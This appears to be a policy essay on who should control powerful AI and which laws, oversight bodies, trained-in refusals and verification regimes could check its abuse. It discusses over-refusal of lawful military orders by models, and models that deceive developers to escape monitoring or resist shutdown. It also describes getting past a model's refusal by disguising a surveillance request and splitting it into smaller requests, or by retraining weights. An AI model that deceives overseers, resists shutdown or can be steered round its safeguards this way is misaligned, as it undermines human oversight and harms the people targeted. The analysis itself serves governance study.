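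AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, explains why such mistakes are likely. Spies can count chips and data centres, but could easily miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that cost far less than its American rivals.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is about to pull decisively ahead, and that analysts would detect a real breakthrough 90% of the time but would also report a breakthrough in 10% of the years without one. Only about 16% of their alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a project that posed no such threat.

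Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone names it, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make them less likely to overreact. They also argue that threats can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the country's power grid.

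They are right that the warning stands even if MAIM is a poor strategy, and anyone planning a national project should expect attacks on it. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, also concludes that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

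Critics of MAIM want to make AI harder to attack. Mazarr suggests that the two countries promise not to strike each other's AI industries, while spreading out and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. This aim counts somewhat against a single project, since one compound is easier to disable than several companies' scattered data centres. However, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that protecting data centres too well could alarm a rival, who might attack before the work was finished.

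### What nuclear history offers

The United States and its allies tried several ways of controlling nuclear technology, and each fits AI in some respects and not in others.

The Manhattan Project began slowly. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort to build a bomb did not start until December 1941. The army then ran the project, with universities and private contractors doing much of the work. It succeeded in less than four years, which shows how quickly a government can gather money and experts once it is convinced. But there was no commercial nuclear industry to take over in 1941, whereas an AI project would have to absorb businesses worth trillions of dollars, with customers all over the world.

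After the war, Congress transferred the nuclear programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The commission's five members needed the Senate's approval and answered to a joint committee of Congress. From January 1947 the commission owned the country's bomb material and the plants that made it, and at first it kept the bombs as well. A state AI project could similarly give a civilian agency custody of the model weights, so that the Pentagon would have to ask before using them. In the nuclear case, however, the armed forces gradually took custody of most of the bombs during the 1950s.

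A 1954 law also gave the commission two conflicting jobs, promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress split them in 1974. A government that owned an AI project and also judged its safety would have the same conflict.

Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against anyone without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner offers this pact as a model for democracies building superintelligence together. But the leaders kept it secret from Congress, which then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and cut Britain off from most of the research. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Allies who join an AI project would need a public treaty and some physical control over the project to guard against being cut off in the same way.

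An ambitious plan to put nuclear materials under international control failed. In March 1946 the American Acheson–Lilienthal report concluded that inspections alone could not stop countries from making atomic bombs. It proposed that an international authority take control of the world's uranium and thorium. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on immediate punishment. On 14 June Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations (Williams 2005), with penalties that no country could veto.

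Under the Baruch plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. *You need to know about the Baruch plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the Soviet objection that the Soviet Union would have to admit intrusive inspectors immediately in return for a promise of American disarmament later. Talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI treaty could fail for the same reason if the United States asked China to stop training its best models while American companies kept theirs.

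In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Zaidi and Dafoe studied the early debate over international control of nuclear weapons for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical plans can win broad support in the face of an extreme danger, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). They also note that the world had seen cities destroyed before it debated nuclear control. There may be no such warning with AI, according to an extract in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

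The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had a more modest job. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors check it. They measure the material, compare it with the records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The agency can't force a country to comply. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

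Inspectors could check some parts of AI development in a similar way, because the most capable models need large numbers of scarce chips in data centres that use a lot of power. Model weights are much harder to track. If someone steals plutonium, the amount left no longer matches the records, but a thief can copy weights without removing the original. A developer can also use the same chips to train a dangerous model one week and answer customers' questions the next.

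The IAEA also does little to restrain countries that already have nuclear weapons. An AI agency with similar powers might stop new countries from building powerful AI while leaving the United States and China free to race.

### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives an unusually detailed plan for a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The paper calls the plan work in progress and says many of the details are probably wrong.

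The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the most advanced AI training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Other countries that agreed to stop such training would receive cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade.

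The United States would get 52% of the shares, the other founders would split 15%, and cooperating countries would get 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

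The vote count may restrain the United States less than it seems to. Only countries could vote, so if companies bought the last 23% and their shares did not count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. It would then be restrained mainly by the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

The plan backs this up with physical controls. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the founders would encrypt the model weights and each hold a part, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders. But the project has to unlock a model to run it, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy it then. The United States might also object that six of the other eight founders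 could unlock the weights without its consent.

The United States might accept such an arrangement because it would share the cost, recruit foreign researchers more easily and secure its supply of chips. Its allies also have some leverage, since a Dutch company makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Forethought concedes that allies are unlikely to threaten to withhold this equipment today, but thinks they might if they believed superintelligence was close.

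The plan leaves out most of the world's people, which its author admits is unjust. It also excludes Taiwan from the founding members to make it easier for China to join, although Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but the Security Council could deadlock it. Public support might also shrink once people learned what their country would have to give up, as Fathom's polling suggested.

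Time may be the biggest obstacle. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) summarises another proposal, in which the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI reached certain abilities, and invite other countries to draft treaties. Intelsat's members began negotiating their permanent agreements in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. A month would be enough only if governments had done most of the drafting beforehand.

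### Steps towards state ownership

Governments have begun to acquire financial stakes in AI and the industries behind it. In August 2025 the United States took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The stake came without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). By October 2026 the United States had announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights it could later exchange for shares, worth about $30 billion in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

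The US government could take stakes in AI developers next. Officials held early talks in 2026 about companies voluntarily handing over shares, and President Trump said in June that his team would look into it. Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, finds common ground between Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, who goes much further and wants the public to own half of the big AI companies. In July Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks.

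A stake of this kind would give the public a share of AI's profits but not necessarily any control. Even if the government bought half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, the founders could still use their special share to outvote it on general matters. The stake would also give officials a reason to regulate the company less strictly. In November, investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion, so a 5% stake would be worth nearly $100 billion. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost the public fund nearly $10 billion, or nearly $100 billion if the fund held 50%.

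Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation has already begun, because it usually starts with shares, subsidies and government contracts rather than a takeover. India, for example, may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam after giving it public support. To limit the conflict of interest, Kalash would put such stakes in a separate fund with few voting rights and keep it away from regulators. That would help, though the government would still have a financial interest in the companies' success.

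Full nationalisation has some support. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in March that it "might be better" if a government built AGI, but that this did not seem very likely. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, always with the same arguments.

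### Comparing the four arrangements

Whoever controls powerful AI will eventually hand it to someone else, so how easily mistakes can be corrected should count for more than the good intentions of the people now in charge.

By that standard, several developers under firm public rules look safer today than one national project. They can expose each other's failures, and the government can punish one without losing access to the technology. This advantage would shrink if one company pulled far ahead or if the government took large stakes in all of them. An international project with real control over its model weights might then be the better choice, but nobody has shown that the technical protections would work or that the US government would accept them.

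| Arrangement | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing private firms | Strong at building models, weaker at stopping foreign spies | Mostly towards customers and investors | Varies with each firm's leaders, and competition wears down promises | Fairly easy while rivals are close and abuses come to light |
| Firms under close state direction | Combines commercial skill with state security | Depends heavily on who is in government | At risk when the state is customer, owner and regulator at once | Moderate, as long as firms can refuse and officials can change supplier |
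| One national project | Potentially the best security, but slower to innovate and an obvious target | A duty to its own citizens, much less to foreigners | Laws apply, but secrecy can hide violations | Hard, because no domestic rival could challenge it |
| International body | Could pool talent and chips, but would decide slowly | Broader, though founding members would come first | Members would watch each other, but might break the treaty in a crisis | Good if members really control the weights and switches, poor if the host can seize them |

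## Rules and checks that do not depend on trusting one actor

An abuse of AI is easier to correct when someone outside the organisation can discover it and has the power to stop it. Four kinds of check could help: laws on developers, oversight of the agencies that use AI, rules trained into the models, and agreements that rival countries can verify. These checks depend on different people, so an official who can dismiss an inspector may have no authority over a judge or a state attorney general.

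### State laws on developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed the main American laws on frontier AI. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because the leading developers will operate in those states and nationwide.

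| Law | Starts | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar, plus a yearly audit by an independent outsider | $1 million, then $3 million |

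California shortens its deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when the incident threatens imminent harm, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required extensive testing and a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also covers some activity before a model goes on sale. The California Legislature's digest says large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, so the public depends on officials to notice omissions. According to Government Technology, New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report every year, and the state's attorney general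 can sue the developers.

The main weakness is that each company writes its own framework. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy SB 53 and kept a different one as its real policy. The fines are also tiny for companies this size; Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Illinois goes furthest, because an outside auditor will check whether the company complied. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says neither of the other two laws has an equivalent. But the developer hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again. A compliance audit also tests only whether a company kept its rules, so it helps little if those rules are weak.

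The California and New York laws barely touch military or intelligence use, since they put duties on developers, not on federal agencies. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The incidents that companies must report in New York include a loss of control that injures someone and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A model that works as intended while helping an agency track protesters would be neither kind of incident.

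### Proposals for federal rules

The federal government has mostly relied on promises from developers. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team test the controls, bring in an outside evaluator and report to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method.

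Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to make such checks compulsory. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the five parts of his plan:

- Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
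- A powerful new model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow about six generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own new models, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year.

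Embedded evaluators are the safeguard most likely to catch a company secretly misusing an unreleased model, because they would be in the building at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but Zvi writes that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators would also need a legal right to report their findings to someone outside the company.

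Compulsory testing can fail because the tester has too few staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and a team needs four weeks to test one. Two teams could test 26 of the 30 models each year, and the other four would be released untested.

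Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, complains, as David Sacks does, that regulation would protect the leading companies from newer rivals. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

Even with exemptions for smaller developers, requiring a licence to train advanced models could deter newcomers. But Amodei's plan leaves other checks in place. Zvi quotes him as opposing a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and as saying that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. The risk that officials would misuse licensing is harder to address. A government that threatened Anthropic over contract terms could, with licensing power, have threatened to block its next model instead. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping the regulator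 separate from the agencies that buy AI, and by requiring it to give written reasons for its decisions and allowing quick appeals to a court.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would give the government much more power. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sanders and Casar also propose a "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

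The bill may ban more than its supporters expect. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. People who think current models are too dangerous may welcome that, but legislators should know they would be voting to outlaw products now in use.

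Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers are serious but warns that such a department could favour politically connected companies. It argues for regulation by the states instead, because capturing one state regulator does less damage than capturing a federal agency. A president plotting to stay in power would find the department useful, since its head would sit in the cabinet and could stop any rival developer. However, states cannot inspect classified programmes or negotiate with China, so their rules cannot entirely replace federal ones.

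Narrower bills carry less of this risk. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, stolen model weights or models that resist shutdown. For the worst incidents, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the Energy Department test the most advanced models before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says developers would have to hand over their models' weights on request. This would make the tests more thorough, but it could also give one government department access to every leading model.

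The president could veto any of these bills. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees some signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting could win that much support.

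### Checks on the agencies that use AI

Rules for developers provide little information about what an agency does with a model after buying it. Four groups can examine what happens inside the government.

| Who checks | What they see | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Briefings and reports, often secret | Cut funding, change the law, demand testimony | Agencies control much of what they hear |
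| Inspectors general | Agency records and staff | Investigate and report to Congress | Cannot order an agency to stop |
| Courts | Evidence from the two sides | Order an agency to stop | Victims may not know they have a case |
| Agency staff | Their own part of the work | Tell an inspector or Congress | May lose their careers |

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, are well placed to examine secret uses of AI because many of their staff have security clearances. But a president can remove them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The defense secretary can also stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though the inspector must then tell Congress within 30 days.

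Courts have more power but often lack a case to decide. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A person on a secret AI-compiled list would face the same problem.

Several bills would give these overseers more to examine. Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would make the Pentagon keep records of how it selected targets, so that others could review its decisions. It would also ban using AI to profile people solely for constitutionally protected activities, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. The ban would also cover help that the Pentagon gives other agencies. Otherwise, a police agency could ask a military unit to do the profiling for it.

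A bipartisan Senate bill, S. 5601, would give large AI contractors 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about an acute national security risk, and the defense secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill would help catch spies and thieves at an AI company, but it would do much less to catch a Pentagon official who misused a model, because the reports go to the Pentagon first.

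Congress could instead get inspectors with security clearances to read a sample of prompts. Suppose a department's staff send 10 million prompts a month and 2,000 of them belong to an abuse. An inspector who read 5,000 at random would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 2,000. The monitoring tool on Claude Gov already gives prompts a risk score, which could narrow the search. If half of the abusive prompts were among the 1% with the highest scores, a random 5,000 from that group would include about 50. Risk scores work less well against someone who splits the abuse into harmless-looking requests, so inspectors would also need to see who sent each prompt and what project it was for.

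### Protection for people who report abuse

Employees can connect fragments of evidence because they hear conversations and know what their colleagues are trying to do. California protects staff who tell regulators or their employer about a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also let staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. The strongest protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer outside those roles who learned that a customer was tracking journalists might not qualify, since the abuse would be unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk.

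The problem is worse when the evidence is classified. An AI company employee who helps run its models for the Pentagon could commit a crime by showing classified prompts to a reporter or to a state official who lacks clearance. That employee needs a federal reporting channel and needs to know about it before anything goes wrong.

Since 1998, US intelligence staff have been able to take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

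The HALO Act would add confidential and anonymous channels for defence staff to report misuse of AI. Congress could also open these channels to contractors and embedded evaluators, and let them go directly to congressional committees if an agency head failed to act on a complaint.

### Rules trained into the models

A model can also refuse an order. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company trains for. Under it, Claude should not help anyone, explicitly including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests, as soldiers and officials sometimes have.

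The constitution gives Claude three tests of whether power is legitimate. The first is whether people gain it by a fair process, such as an election, or through fraud and coercion. The second is whether courts, voters and the press can still hold them to account. The third is whether they act openly. An absolute rule covers only the most extreme attempts to seize control of a society, its armed forces or its economy, and Claude has to weigh everything else case by case.

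OpenAI reorganised its own document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Faithfulness to human intent is now its foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and human agency is another of its five main values. The 2025 version was more specific about government abuse and ruled out using OpenAI's models for persecution or mass surveillance. In both companies, the people who write the document also train the model. If they wanted to seize power themselves, they could change the training without changing the published text. Outside tests for hidden loyalties would therefore restrain a developer more than its own written promise would.

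The documents may not apply fully to government models either. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. The public does not know how much of the constitution Claude Gov follows.

Even a well-trained model may comply if an official lies about the purpose of a request or splits it into smaller ones. Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and an agency can switch to an open model that has none. Under its constitution, Claude also should not, for now, report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment about when to do so. The official who gave an order may therefore be the only person who knows that Claude refused it.

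If refusals work, a model that will not help with a coup could save a democracy, but whoever decides what it refuses gains influence over the government that depends on it. The D.C. Circuit was worried about this influence when it treated trained refusals as a way of manipulating a product. A model might also wrongly refuse an urgent order during an invasion, such as one to cut off a region's phone network, because the order resembles the start of a coup.

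An AI model that can refuse unlawful military orders would probably refuse far more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose an armed force gives a model 10 million orders a year, of which 100 are unlawful. If the model refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will refuse 99 orders correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Commanders would reasonably demand a way to override these refusals. But if the officer who gave an unlawful order could override the refusal without anyone else's approval, the model would offer very little protection.

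One compromise is to require approval from a second official outside the chain of command, who would have to answer within minutes, and to send a record of every override to an inspector general. This would be too slow for a missile defence system that has to fire within seconds. It is safer to limit what such a system's software can do, for example by letting it shoot only at incoming missiles, so that it does not have to judge orders.

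Legislators could also write a short public list of orders that every government model must refuse, such as helping to cancel an election. Developers would train models to follow the list, and independent testers would check that the models followed it. The companies would then have less say over the state, and the Pentagon would know in advance what the model would refuse. No list can cover every abuse, but if several developers followed the same one, a president would find it harder to get around by changing supplier.

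### Agreements that rivals can verify

Domestic laws cannot assure either the United States or China that the other is slowing AI development. Each government would want to check the other's largest training runs, and could start by counting chips.

A training run at the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 2.9 million days, so finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips. With cooling, they might use 40 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. Satellites and power records could reveal a site that large. But newer chips are faster, so the same run needs fewer of them each year.

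Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights they were processing. Inspectors could check whether the snapshots matched a training run that the developer had declared. They could examine a random sample instead of every chip. If a site secretly used 5% of its 100,000 chips for a banned project, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those chips more than 99% of the time.

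The method depends on knowing where all the chips are. A country could smuggle some into an undeclared site, tamper with their records, or use a better algorithm to train a dangerous model below the threshold. Either side might also fear that inspectors would steal its secrets. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Zvi says Amodei supports, would require a way to confirm the location of exported American chips. That could catch smugglers, but it would let the United States track China's chips without giving China the same ability, so it is not yet a basis for a treaty.

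Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is an easier form of cooperation to start with. The hotline could keep a runaway cyberattack from being mistaken for an act of war, but each side would choose what to tell the other.

Governments may need to measure AI progress at home before they can verify it abroad. Representative George Whitesides says Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly companies are automating AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. His bill with Representative Pat Harrigan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track this, but companies could choose whether to take part.

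Verification works best for large physical objects. A ban on autonomous weapons, such as the one some countries want from the Geneva talks, would be much harder to verify because a software update could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one overnight.

### An unlawful surveillance order

Suppose a White House adviser tells a military intelligence unit to identify everyone who attended anti-government protests in three cities. The unit buys phone location data and matches it with names. It then has an AI model read the messages and travel records of a million people and list the likely organisers. The order is unlawful because it targets people for protected speech. Officials classify the project as counter-terrorism, so few people know about it.

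The state laws on developers probably would not cover this case, because the model has not malfunctioned, nobody has died, and the company may not be able to see the prompts. If staff with security clearances monitor the company's filters, one of them might notice, but would have to take the evidence to a federal inspector rather than to California officials.

Chip monitoring would miss it too. A model that uses 200 billion operations per token would need about 4 × 10²¹ operations to read a million files of 20,000 tokens each. That is 1/25,000 of the threshold in the state laws, and the 29,000 chips in the earlier example could finish the reading in minutes.

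The model has a better chance of stopping the project, but it can still fail. It refuses when an analyst asks for a list of protest organisers. The analyst's supervisor then describes the same people as possible victims of a foreign hacking campaign and splits the work into smaller requests, and the model complies. Its refusal delayed the project and showed the analyst that something was wrong, but it alerted nobody else.

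The outcome now depends on the analyst. The inspector general could take 14 days to assess a complaint, which could then take another seven to reach Congress. By then the list would be finished. The committees could still demand the records and threaten the unit's funding, and if the story became public, the people on the list could show a court that the government had targeted them. If the analyst stayed silent to protect their career, an inspector could still find the first refusal in the unit's logs, but only if Congress had required the unit to keep them and assigned someone outside it to read them.
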